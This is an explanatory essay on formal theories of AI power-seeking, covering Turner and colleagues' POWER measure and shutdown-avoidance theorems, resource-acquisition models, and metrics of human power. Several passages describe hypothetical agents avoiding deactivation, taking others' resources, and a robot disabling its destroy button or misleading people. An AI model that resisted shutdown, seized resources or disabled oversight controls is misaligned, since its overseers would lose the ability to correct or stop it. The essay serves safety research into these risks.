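That suspicion is hard to test while both sides argue about what a machine would want. Turner and colleagues therefore asked whether, in a given environment, gaining power is the best behaviour for most of the goals an agent could have. If so, an agent needs only a goal and the competence to pursue it, not ambition, to seek power. They represent a goal by a reward function and a highly intelligent agent by an optimal policy, so nothing in the model corresponds to a human drive.

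"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" found that whether optimal behavior tends to involve seeking power depends on the structure of the environment. In many environments where the agent could be switched off or destroyed, most reward functions make it best to keep going and keep options open. The paper notes that this doesn't prove that hypothetical superintelligent systems will seek power.

Turner had a second reason for the work, which he described to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He had earlier devised a way to stop AI systems from doing accidental damage, by penalising a system for changing how well it could pursue some randomly generated goals. In one test, a program could either shove a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route. The penalty made shoving the box less attractive, although the random goals had no particular connection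 to what people care about. Turner had no formal explanation for this. While looking for one in tiny environments, he realised that the explanation would also account for Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner and colleagues chose the dispositional view from among philosophers' many accounts of power. On this view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, while somebody who is tied up has little power because most goals are harder to achieve. Turner also pointed out on AXRP that the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power".

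Under this definition, an agent can have power without using it or even wanting it. A rich hermit who never spends anything is still powerful. The definition leaves out other things people mean by power, such as the resources an agent holds, its effect on other agents, and whether it is clever enough to use its opportunities.

To measure an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, we have to specify which goals the range includes and how to combine the agent's ability to achieve each one. Turner and colleagues represent the range as a probability distribution over reward functions and average the agent's ability over that distribution.

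### From optimal value to POWER

A state's average optimal value is its optimal value, V(s), averaged over the distribution. It measures how well an agent starting there could do across many goals, but Turner and colleagues point out two defects in using it as a measure of power.

One defect of average optimal value is that it includes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. Suppose doorways A and B both lead only into the same room, and being in A is worth 1 and being in B is worth 0. Doorway A's average optimal value is then 1 higher, although an agent can do the same things from either.

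The other defect is that the average usually grows without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1, without a matching increase in the agent's control over its future. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 0.5 at every step collects a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.5 and 50 when γ is 0.99.

POWER corrects both defects:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the best policy would collect from the next step onwards, with earlier steps weighted more heavily, averaged again over all the goals in the distribution. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

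### A building with eight rooms

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with an environment of eight states, which can be pictured as a building. The agent starts in a hall with three exits. The first leads to a dead end, where the agent stays forever. The second leads to a landing on the left and then to rooms L1 and L2. The third leads to a landing on the right and then to rooms R1 and R2. On either side, the agent can move between the two rooms but cannot return to the hall. It can stay in L1, R1 or R2 indefinitely, but after one step in L2 it has to go back to L1.

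Suppose each room's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward at every step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of the dead end is 1/2.

From R1, the agent can choose whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward and stay there. The higher of two such numbers averages 2/3, because two random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into three pieces that average 1/3 in length, and two of those pieces lie below the higher point. The POWER of R1 is therefore 2/3.

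From L1, the agent stays if L1 has the higher reward and alternates between the rooms if L2 does. In both cases it gets the higher of the two rewards on the next step, L1's own reward on the step after that, and so on in turn. The higher reward averages 2/3 and L1's own reward averages 1/2. Each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the POWER of L1 is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

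| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimal value of the dead end | 1.00 | 5.00 | 50.00 |
| Average optimal value of L1 | 1.11 | 5.79 | 58.29 |
| Average optimal value of R1 | 1.17 | 6.50 | 66.50 |
| POWER of the dead end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| POWER of L1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| POWER of R1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both measures rank the three rooms in the same order, but only POWER stays on the same scale as γ changes. The POWER of L1 falls slightly as γ rises because a more patient agent gives more weight to the steps on which it can't choose.

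Turner and colleagues also prove that a state's POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. In this building that limit is 8/9, and a room would reach it only if the agent could get from there to any room in one step and stay. They show that the POWER of two states differs by at most 1 − γ if the agent can move between them in one step in either direction and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.5, for example, L2 has a POWER of 0.56 and L1 has 0.61. The difference almost vanishes for a very patient agent, one with γ close to 1, because one step hardly matters.

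### A rival measure that ranks the rooms differently

Information-theoretic empowerment is another, older attempt to measure how much an agent can do. It is the most information that the agent's actions can carry about what it will observe *n* steps later. In a deterministic environment where the agent can observe its state, this is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach in *n* steps.

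From L1, the agent can be in L1 or L2 after any number of steps. From R1, it can be in R1 or R2. So L1 and R1 both have an empowerment of log 2, and the dead end has log 1 = 0. The fact that the agent can't stay in L2 affects POWER but not empowerment. Two researchers might agree that power is the ability to do many different things and still disagree about whether R1 gives an agent more of it than L1. This would matter if they used their measures to restrain a system, since a penalty on gaining empowerment would be the same on both sides of the building, but a penalty on gaining POWER would differ.

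Turner and colleagues object to empowerment on similar grounds. They add that the choice of horizon *n* is arbitrary, and that in one of their examples the value keeps changing between odd and even horizons. They accept that considering whole paths instead of end points might repair empowerment. That would work in the building, where two different policies are possible from L1 and three from R1. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner claims only that POWER "seems better" than empowerment, which is about as much as these examples support.

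### Actions that seek POWER

An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Under this definition, two tied actions each seek more POWER than the other. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, the landing on the right has a POWER of 0.67 and the landing on the left has 0.61, the same as L1. Going right from the hall therefore seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than entering the dead end.

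Turner and colleagues deliberately defined POWER-seeking as a comparison between actions. Staying alive with a few options seeks more POWER than dying, but less than staying alive with many. Whether going left is POWER-seeking therefore depends on the action it is compared with.

The definition also leaves out the agent's reasons. An agent that goes right only because R2 has the highest reward in the building takes the POWER-seeking action, even if it never uses any of its other options. Many people would say that an agent "seeks power" only if it acts in order to get power, and in that sense this agent isn't seeking it.

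### When the dead end has the most POWER

The reward distribution need not be uniform. Suppose it always assigns a reward of 1 to the dead end and 0 to every other state. The POWER of the dead end is then 1, the highest possible, and the POWER of R1 is 0. If the only reward is in L1, then L1 has the highest POWER.

This follows from the definition, since the range of goals has shrunk to one. But it threatens the purpose of the work, because someone who expects AI systems to be ambitious and someone who doesn't could each choose a distribution that supports what they already believe. Turner and colleagues ask in what sense the dead end has less POWER than R1 if one distribution can reverse the order.

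They answer by comparing each distribution with its shuffled versions. All the reward functions produced by shuffling which rooms get which rewards, including the original, form a reward function's orbit. If one room has a reward of 1 and the other seven have 0, the orbit has eight members, one for each room that could have the 1. If all eight rewards differ, it has 40,320. A distribution over reward functions can be shuffled the same way. When every room's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, shuffling leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has only one member.

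Turner and colleagues then say that one state has at least as much POWER as another *for most distributions* if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. Ties don't count, and every other distribution in the orbit counts equally, however likely anyone is to choose it.

The building shows what this means in practice. Compare R1 with L1, using γ = 0.5 and the orbit of reward functions with a single reward of 1:

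- If the reward is in R1 or R2, R1 has more POWER.
- If the reward is in L1 or L2, L1 has more POWER.
- If it is in any of the other four rooms, neither has any POWER, because the agent can't get there from either.

With a reward of 1 in one room, the count is two against two. Putting a reward of 1 in each of two rooms gives an orbit of 28 reward functions. Eleven of them give R1 more POWER, nine give L1 more, and eight tie. R1 leads because of the two cases in which the rewards are in L2 and one of the rooms on the right. In those cases, an agent on the right can collect 1 at every step, but an agent on the left can collect it only at every other step.

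### Why the larger set of options cannot lose

In such a count, R1 is better under at least as many reward functions as L1 is, because each one that makes L1 better has its own shuffled version that makes R1 better.

Suppose that under some reward function the agent can do better from L1 than from R1. Make the twin by swapping the rewards of L1 and R1, and also those of L2 and R2. (The full argument swaps the two landings as well, but the agent never returns to them from these rooms.) Now compare the two sides again:

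1. The rewards that made the left attractive are now on the right. An agent on the right can copy any plan that was possible on the left, because it too can stay in the first room or alternate between the two. From R1 it can therefore now do at least as well as it could from L1 before.
2. The rewards that were on the right are now on the left, where the agent has fewer plans. From L1 it can therefore now do no better than it could from R1 before.
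3. Since L1 used to be better than R1, R1 is now better than L1.

For example, let the rewards be 0.6 in L1, 0.8 in L2, 0.5 in R1 and 0.1 in R2, with γ = 0.5. From L1, the agent alternates between L2 and L1 and averages 0.73. From R1, it stays put and gets 0.5. After the swap, it gets 0.8 from R1 by moving to R2 and staying there, and 0.5 from L1.

Swapping the rewards a second time restores the original, so two different reward functions never have the same twin. Each member of an orbit that puts L1 ahead therefore has its own twin that puts R1 ahead, so at least as many members put R1 ahead as L1. But a reward function that puts R1 ahead may have a twin that doesn't put L1 ahead. For example, if the rewards of 1 are in L2 and R1, then R1 is ahead, but swapping moves them to R2 and L1, and L1 and R1 tie.

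The same argument applies to distributions, because each comparison still holds after averaging. It also applies to a single known reward function, which is a distribution with only one possible outcome, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone being uncertain about the agent's goal.

This answers one part of the sceptics' suspicion well, because the argument assumes only that the agent does the best it can, and the advantage of going right comes entirely from the layout of the building. The argument doesn't address the other part, which is whether the systems people build will resemble an optimal policy for a shuffled reward function. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far theorems of this kind bear on existential risk. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post explaining the results, Turner himself called the post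 correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

### The theorems and their conditions

The general theorems replace the two sides of the building with any two sets of options. An option is the discounted time the agent spends in each state under some policy. Some options are not strictly the best for any reward function. For example, alternating between R1 and R2 is never strictly better than staying in whichever has the higher reward. The theorems can ignore such options in the smaller set, so the larger set only has to contain copies of the rest.

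If some swap of states turns one state's options into a subset of another's, the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, at every discount rate. If the larger set also contains an additional option that is strictly best for some reward function, then it is false that the state with the smaller set has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. R1 and L1 meet both conditions. As a result, R1 has strictly more POWER than L1 whenever the rooms' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous, bounded distribution and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, so the result is not specific to the uniform distribution.

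The theorem compares two states at a time. It shows that L1 has more power than the dead end for most distributions, and that R1 has more power than L1 for most distributions, but not necessarily the same ones. Turner and colleagues warn that it therefore doesn't show that all three states come in that order for most distributions.

**Keeping options open.** Suppose the agent is at a fork and the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow the other. Under two conditions, the action with more options is favoured for most distributions, again at every discount rate:

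- If the agent can't return to the fork after taking the action with fewer options, the other action seeks at least as much POWER.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond the fork only by choosing one of these two actions there (or an equivalent one), the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal.

On AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone planning a trip to the grocery store who could call a friend to ask for a lift, or call the friend and say "I hate you, get out of my life." Asking politely leaves open almost every option that the insult does, and also the option of getting a lift.

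But the copy has to be exact, a requirement Turner called "delicate". In the building, one more corridor between the hall and the rooms on the left would break this requirement. Paths on the left would then pass through four rooms, while those on the right would pass through only three. The theorem would no longer apply, even though the corridor gives an agent on the left nothing useful to do.

The remaining results avoid this problem by considering agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. The corridors such an agent passes through don't affect this average, which depends only on where it settles. If one set of places to settle contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining places worth settling in, then for most distributions over reward functions an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller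 one.

These policies therefore tend not to settle in any one particular state if there are others where the agent could stay for ever. They may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room even if most reward functions give it no reason to stop there. But researchers often model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so a policy that ends up anywhere else must avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

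"Most" guarantees only that the reward functions favouring shutdown don't outnumber those against it, but the actual majority is often much larger. In the building, the agent can settle in the dead end, L1, R1 or R2. If no two rooms have the same reward, each of these has the highest reward of the four in exactly a quarter of all shufflings, so the dead end is best in at most a quarter. If there were 1,000 places to settle, shutdown would be best in at most one shuffling in 1,000. With rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, the dead end is best about 24 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for going left and 47 per cent for going right. An agent that cared only about the next step would choose each exit a third of the time.

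### Pac-Man's last screen

Turner and colleagues apply the shutdown result to the video game Pac-Man. A ghost is next to the player, on the left, so going left ends the game, while going anywhere else leaves thousands of outcomes possible. For most ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes, a patient agent avoids the ghost, even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's score. On AXRP, Turner explained this with the same kind of swap. Exchanging the reward for dying to this ghost with the reward for, say, dying on level 53 turns a goal of dying now into a goal of staying alive.

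Filan asked what happens if every game ends on an identical screen that says only "game over". Dying now and dying on level 53 then lead to the same final state, so there are no rewards to exchange. Turner agreed that perfectly farsighted agents would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. Filan said he wouldn't expect smart agents to behave like that, and Turner accepted that perfectly farsighted agents are a poor model here and suggested a discount rate slightly below 1 instead. Turner also suspected that a weaker conclusion would hold if the copy were almost exact, but he had no proof.

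Two people could agree on the definition of POWER and on every theorem, yet disagree about whether a patient agent tends to avoid the ghost, because only one of them included the final score in the description of the last screen. Kenton and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the thermometer, where their verdict depended on which variables the modeller had included.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

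POWER is an average of optimal values, but this definition does not guarantee that optimal policies seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in a small environment with uniformly distributed rewards. As γ approaches 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

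An action that increases POWER is not always likely to be optimal. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a person who can teleport to anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could spend an extra moment upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade increases their power, but almost everyone wants to be somewhere else and should just go there. POWER is an average, so a large benefit for a few goals can raise it, whereas the chance that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals favour it. The two measures agree when a very patient agent has to choose between two separate sets of places to settle and one contains a copy of the other. The larger set then gives more POWER and is more likely to be the optimal choice.

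Turner told Filan that the claim that agents tend to seek power could have turned out to be false, and that under some narrow conditions it is. Some alignment researchers who already believed the claim became suspicious of his model in response. They could instead have asked which environments they had in mind when they agreed with the claim.

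## How the formal measure of power differs from acquiring resources

The definition of POWER refers only to states, the moves an agent can make between them, a discount rate and a distribution over goals. It doesn't mention money, computers or control over people, which are what people usually imagine when they worry that an AI system will gain power. Money adds to an agent's POWER only if it lets the agent reach states that it couldn't otherwise reach, or reach them sooner. Other people are just part of the rules that determine which state comes next, so a guard who might lock a door enters the formula in the same way as a wind that might blow it shut.

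Extrapolating from their theorems, Turner and colleagues conjecture that a very patient agent, one with a discount factor γ close to 1, will usually do best by gathering resources, and that any other agents will lose out as a result. But resources don't appear in the theorems, and the model has only one agent.

### Money that adds no POWER

Suppose an agent has 100 coins and can throw coins away. It can do anything it could have done with 60 coins, because it can throw away 40 first. If the agent is so patient that the delay doesn't matter, it has at least as much POWER with 100 coins as with 60, for any distribution over goals.

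But if the agent can also earn coins whenever it likes, it can do anything with 60 coins that it could have done with 100, after a delay, so its POWER is the same either way. In general, a very patient agent can't raise its POWER by a move whose result is certain, because its POWER already includes everything it could reach by making that move. In the eight-room building, the hall has a POWER of about 0.81 for such an agent, and every exit leads to less, with 0.67 on the right, 0.58 on the left and 0.50 in the dead end. Seeking POWER there means choosing the exit on the right, which loses the least.

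Suppose a company gives an AI system a trading account, and the system makes a fortune over the next year. The system's wealth grows all year. POWER, with γ close to 1, rises almost entirely on the day the company hands over the account, because the fortune is within the system's reach from then on. Someone who measures power by wealth would therefore set an alarm on the system's bank balance, while someone who uses POWER would set one on its permissions.

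### A model that contains resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built resources into their model from the start. Some writers had argued that powerful AI systems would leave humans alone because resources are plentiful elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked what an agent would have to be like for that to be true.

The universe in this model consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, preserve them or bring in new ones. Resources include energy, matter and technologies that turn some resources into others. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and it follows a strategy that maximizes this sum.

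For example, suppose an AI system cares only about how many chairs its workshop contains at the end. It has two units of energy, and each chair takes one. If it uses one unit to run a sawmill in a nearby forest, it gets that unit back and two more from the wood. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a *cheap lunch*: it may borrow resources, but it loses none and gains new ones. The system can make two chairs if it leaves the forest alone and four if it doesn't, so every optimal strategy takes wood from the forest. They prove that optimal strategies take resources from any region the agent is indifferent to, as long as a cheap lunch there makes possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve.

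If the workshop has room for only two chairs, the extra energy is useless, so leaving the wood is as good as taking it. Their theorem then guarantees only that *some* optimal strategy takes the wood. If the system does care about the forest, it still takes the wood when an intact forest is worth one chair to it, because it gains two chairs, but it leaves the trees alone when the forest is worth three.

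Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about, provided there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. In a region it cares about, it turns bits into 1s or burns them, and leaves at most one 0. They imagine that humans live in one region and have their own preferences about its bits. The agent is unlikely to satisfy these preferences whether or not it cares about the region.

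This answers the claim that powerful systems would ignore us, but only for agents like the one in the model. That agent knows what all its actions will do, and no resource ever harms it, as one might by attracting thieves. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that physics has no such boundaries between regions and that no real system could calculate the best strategy. Their agent also stands outside its environment, so the model can represent the agent's own death only crudely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results with such specific assumptions offer limited support for a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations.

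They also prove only that the agent takes some action in the forest that brings in resources, which could mean buying timber from the owners rather than seizing the forest. They expect an agent to trade for as long as trading gains it more than force would. How it treats people depends on how strong it is compared with them, which the theorems don't settle.

This model and POWER differ in the case of the chair-maker with a full workshop. The system's goal gives it no reason to want the wood, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't predict that it will take any. POWER averages over many goals, including some for which the wood would be useful, so having the wood can still increase the system's POWER. Someone who knows a system's goal would do better with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, but without that knowledge they have to use something like POWER.

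### A detour for most goals

People often go out of their way to get resources, and whether doing so is worth it depends on what they want. A simple layout shows that the same is true of POWER. The layout's numbers match those of the counterexample in which Turner and colleagues found that the action leading to more POWER was usually not the best one.

Suppose an agent can go to room A or room B, and can stay forever in any room it enters. From A it can move on to B, and from B to C, but it can't go back. Going to A therefore leaves three rooms available, while going to B leaves two. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the agent is very patient, A's POWER is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, and B's is 2/3, the average of the highest of two. But A is the best room for only a third of reward functions, and for the rest the agent should go straight to B.

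Under the goals that favour B, the agent gains very little by skipping A, since it reaches the room it wants only one step sooner. Under the goals that favour A, it gains an average of 0.25 at every step for ever, because A's reward is that much higher than the next best. POWER adds up these gains, so A has more POWER even though more goals favour B.

Two researchers who agree that power is "useful for most goals" could therefore want warnings about different moves. One wants to predict what a system with an unknown goal will probably do, and should expect it to go to B. The other worries about the minority of goals for which going to A would be enormously valuable, and has a reason to watch for that move even though most systems wouldn't make it.

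### The winning lottery ticket

POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. A customer in a shop that sells lottery tickets could pick the winning one, since a policy that picks it exists. But Turner and colleagues point out that it would be wrong to say this customer has the power to win with high probability.

One formal example is an environment where the agent has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the starting state, half of the actions lead to a state on the left and half to a state on the right. On the left, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, one leads to outcome 4, and all the others lead to outcome 5. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find outcomes 1, 2 and 5 but will almost certainly never find 3 or 4.

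The revised measure replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows for that goal, and then averages as before. Ordinary POWER is the special case in which the agent always knows an optimal policy. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the values are:

| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
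| Everything except how to reach outcomes 3 and 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Ordinary POWER favours going right, but an agent that can't find the two rare actions has more power on the left. In the first column, the agent also gains power by learning, without moving. This matches everyday usage well, since we say that a burglar who learns the combination of a safe has become more powerful.

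Which version is better depends on the safety question. Ordinary POWER may suit an engineer who is deciding whether a system can break out of a sealed test environment. It assumes the best possible policy, so it sets an upper limit on what any system could do, including by exploiting a flaw in the seal that nobody has noticed. Estimating what a particular model could do now requires the revised measure, which depends on the policies the model knows. Those are difficult to find out, especially if the model hides some of its abilities.

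### What a defender of empowerment could say

In a deterministic world, information-theoretic empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach after *n* steps. The measure does not take goals into account, and Turner and colleagues object that it also ignores how an agent's choices combine.

Suppose a traveller takes one of two trains in the morning and then settles permanently in one of two towns. On one railway, each train goes to a different town, and the scenic train goes north. On another, both trains stop at both towns. On either railway, she could be on either train after one step and in either town after any later step, so her empowerment is one bit at every horizon. But if she wants to take the scenic train and live in the southern town, she can do both only on the second railway. With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a discount factor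 of γ = 0.5, her POWER at the start is 0.62 on the first railway and 0.67 on the second.

A defender of empowerment could reply that we should count possible journeys rather than destinations. The first railway allows two journeys and the second allows four, so the traveller's empowerment would be one bit on the first and two bits on the second. Turner and colleagues accept this but still think POWER suits MDPs better because it is based on optimal value.

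A defender of empowerment could add that POWER also needs arbitrary choices, namely the discount rate and the distribution over goals. Choosing a distribution that rewards only the dead end can make the dead end look powerful under POWER, but not under empowerment. Empowerment does treat a thousand nearly identical rooms as a thousand options, but so does POWER if each room's reward is drawn independently, since the best of a thousand draws is nearly always close to 1. Neither measure has a clear advantage here, and both need someone to specify which differences between states matter.

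### Power over other people

All these measures concern what an agent can do, or power *to*. Much of the fear of AI is about power *over* people, and an agent can gain one without the other. If somebody gives an AI system a spare generator, the system can do more and nobody can do less. If it gets the only generator in a hospital, patients are in danger, but the system's own POWER rises by the same amount.

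Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. They cite research on games with a human player, in which a program that minimised the human's empowerment behaved like an adversary and programs that maximised it were helpful.

Harris and the forum user simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, continued a series of experiments that measured POWER separately for a human and an AI system. In the basic experiment, the two move around a 3-by-3 grid, which gives 81 possible arrangements. For each reward function, the human first learns the best policy in a world without the AI. The AI then learns its best policy given the human's, which stays fixed. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their policies seem fixed by comparison.

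The AI's POWER is its average optimal value given the human's policy, rescaled as before. The human's POWER is the average value that the human's old policies achieve with the AI present. This resembles the revised measure for the lottery, because the human still follows the best policy it learned before the world changed.

The results depend on how the two sets of goals are related:

- When the human and the AI always have the same reward function, their POWERs are equal in every arrangement. The human has more POWER when the AI is in the middle of the grid, where it can move most freely, because the AI uses that freedom for their shared goal.
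- When their reward functions are independent, the human has the most POWER when it is in the middle and the AI is in a corner. The more options the AI has, the less POWER the human has.

The second result supports the conjecture about harm to other agents, since the two agents' goals are unrelated and neither agent aims to hurt the other. However, the grid has only nine squares, and the human in the model cannot adapt. The result provides little evidence about two roughly equal opponents, as in chess, or about agents with only partial information.

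### Measuring what humans can do

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving AI systems the task of increasing human power and sharing it fairly. Their system, which they call the robot, doesn't know or guess what anybody wants. It considers many goals that a person might have, where a goal is just a set of states that the person would like the world to be in. For each goal, it estimates the probability *p* that the person would achieve it. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes and habits, what other people do and what the robot itself does. The person's power, in bits, is

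log₂ Σ *p*^ζ,

where the sum runs over the possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1, normally 2. Somebody who can choose between *k* goals and achieve any of them for certain has log₂ *k* bits.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Under one axiom, a person gains power if a goal they can already achieve fairly reliably becomes more achievable and a less achievable goal becomes less achievable by the same amount. Under another, a person's power in two unconnected situations is the sum of their power in each.

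A person might get one fixed outcome, a choice between two certain outcomes, or a choice between two coin tosses, where each toss leads to one of two outcomes and all four outcomes are different. The three measures give these values (POWER with uniform rewards):

| | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham (ζ = 2) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Two coin tosses | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.62 |
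| Two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 |

For a single person choosing between guaranteed outcomes, the measures always rank situations in the same order, and bits and averages differ only as units. The rankings differ when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that maximised empowerment would rate the coin tosses as highly as the guaranteed outcomes, while one that used Heitzig and Potham's measure would have no reason to offer the tosses instead of the fixed outcome.

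To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham have the robot minimize the sum of 2^(−power) over everyone. If two people have one bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, that person's term becomes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however much the other person gains. The robot would therefore never make that trade, whereas a robot that maximized the total number of bits would make it whenever the other person gained more than one bit.

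In the simple situations they analyse, such a robot wouldn't offer people as many options as possible, because people choose badly from long menus. If a person chose wrongly 10 per cent of the time, it would ask them to confirm an order once before obeying. In a small grid where a locked door blocked a human's way, a simulated robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, although nobody had told it where the human wanted to go.

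If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If it believes it helps people a great deal, it may disable both. It might mislead people about one another's intentions if doing so helped those people achieve more. It could also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it understands. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when human power, by their measure, goes up.

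People can disagree about whether a robot is safe because they think differently about human power. Someone who thinks humans are powerful if they can achieve many goals might accept a helpful robot that nobody can destroy, while a person who thinks humans must keep power over the robot would reject it, even if every calculation in its design were correct. Heitzig and Potham include "destroy the robot" among the possible goals in their analysis of the buttons, but it is only one goal among many. They leave the power that some people have over others for later work.

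### Choosing what to monitor

The differences matter most to someone deciding what to record while an AI system runs. Suppose a company's system is patient, meaning γ is close to 1, and four things happen.

| Event | System's wealth | System's POWER | POWER given what it knows | Staff's power to achieve their goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives it a trading account that it knows how to use | Same | Rises | Rises | Same |
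| It makes a fortune with the account | Rises | About the same | About the same | Same |
| It works out a password that it could have typed all along | Same | Same | Rises | Same |
| It takes the staff's generator, as it always could have but nobody expected | Rises | Same | Same | Falls |

No single column in the table captures all four events. The system's POWER would not change when it took the generator, because taking it was already one of its options. An evaluator who relies on POWER would therefore have to compare the action with what the system could have done instead, or also record what the staff can do. Wealth is much easier to measure than anything else in the table, but tracking it would miss the password.

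Evaluators will also meet choices that no measure can rank unless the agent's goal is known, such as one between more money and more information. Tarsney argues that this is a general problem. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for almost any goal is partly true, but that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless we know something about what it wants. He expects the claim to predict more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Their options are easier to rank, because an option that puts almost every outcome within reach is good for almost any goal.

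## What it means for a policy to tend to seek power

People can agree on which option gives an agent more power and still disagree about what it means to say that optimal policies tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues use "tend" to describe how many reward functions make seeking power optimal, and "seek" to describe moving toward options that give the agent more power. Many readers instead take "tend" as a prediction about what agents will do and "seek" as a description of their motives.

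### Counting goals that nobody picks at random

The theorems count every permutation of the rewards equally, but Turner and colleagues note that designers may be more likely to specify some permutations than others.

Suppose a cleaning robot has finished its work and can either switch itself off or stay on in the kitchen, the hall or the office. The four outcomes have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, which gives 24 possible arrangements. Switching off has the highest reward in six of them and staying on is optimal in the other 18, so optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in this example.

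But the owner wants the robot off at night and will deliberately choose one of the six arrangements that make it shut down. If one owner in ten mistakenly puts the rewards in a random order, 7.5 per cent of robots will avoid shutdown, so 75 per cent would be ten times too high as a forecast. The one-in-ten figure depends on knowledge about owners, which the theorem does not include.

The kind of mistake matters too. If an owner accidentally swaps two of the four rewards at random, the top reward moves away from switching off half the time. With 1,000 rooms instead of three, a single random swap would do this only about once in 500 times, while randomly shuffling all the rewards would do it 99.9 per cent of the time. Adding rooms therefore makes a full shuffle more likely to favour a room over switching off, but makes a single swap less likely to do so.

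Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the bad kind of power-seeking. That may well be true, but showing it requires evidence about how designers work and what mistakes they make.

### Moving towards power without wanting it

Whether an action counts as seeking POWER under the formal definition does not depend on the agent's reasons, but those reasons affect what the agent does when its options change. Suppose a courier robot has to choose between two corridors and can't turn back. The left corridor leads to one office and the right corridor to three. The robot goes right because its parcel is for an office there, and going right is the POWER-seeking action.

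Now suppose the building manager moves the two other offices on the right to the left corridor. Going left is now the POWER-seeking action, but the robot still goes right because its parcel still belongs there. A robot that wanted to keep its options open would switch to the left corridor. So "seeks power" predicts what a system will do when its options move only if the phrase has its everyday meaning, not its formal one. The difference also affects what the manager should do, because moving offices would redirect a robot that wanted options but wouldn't redirect this one.

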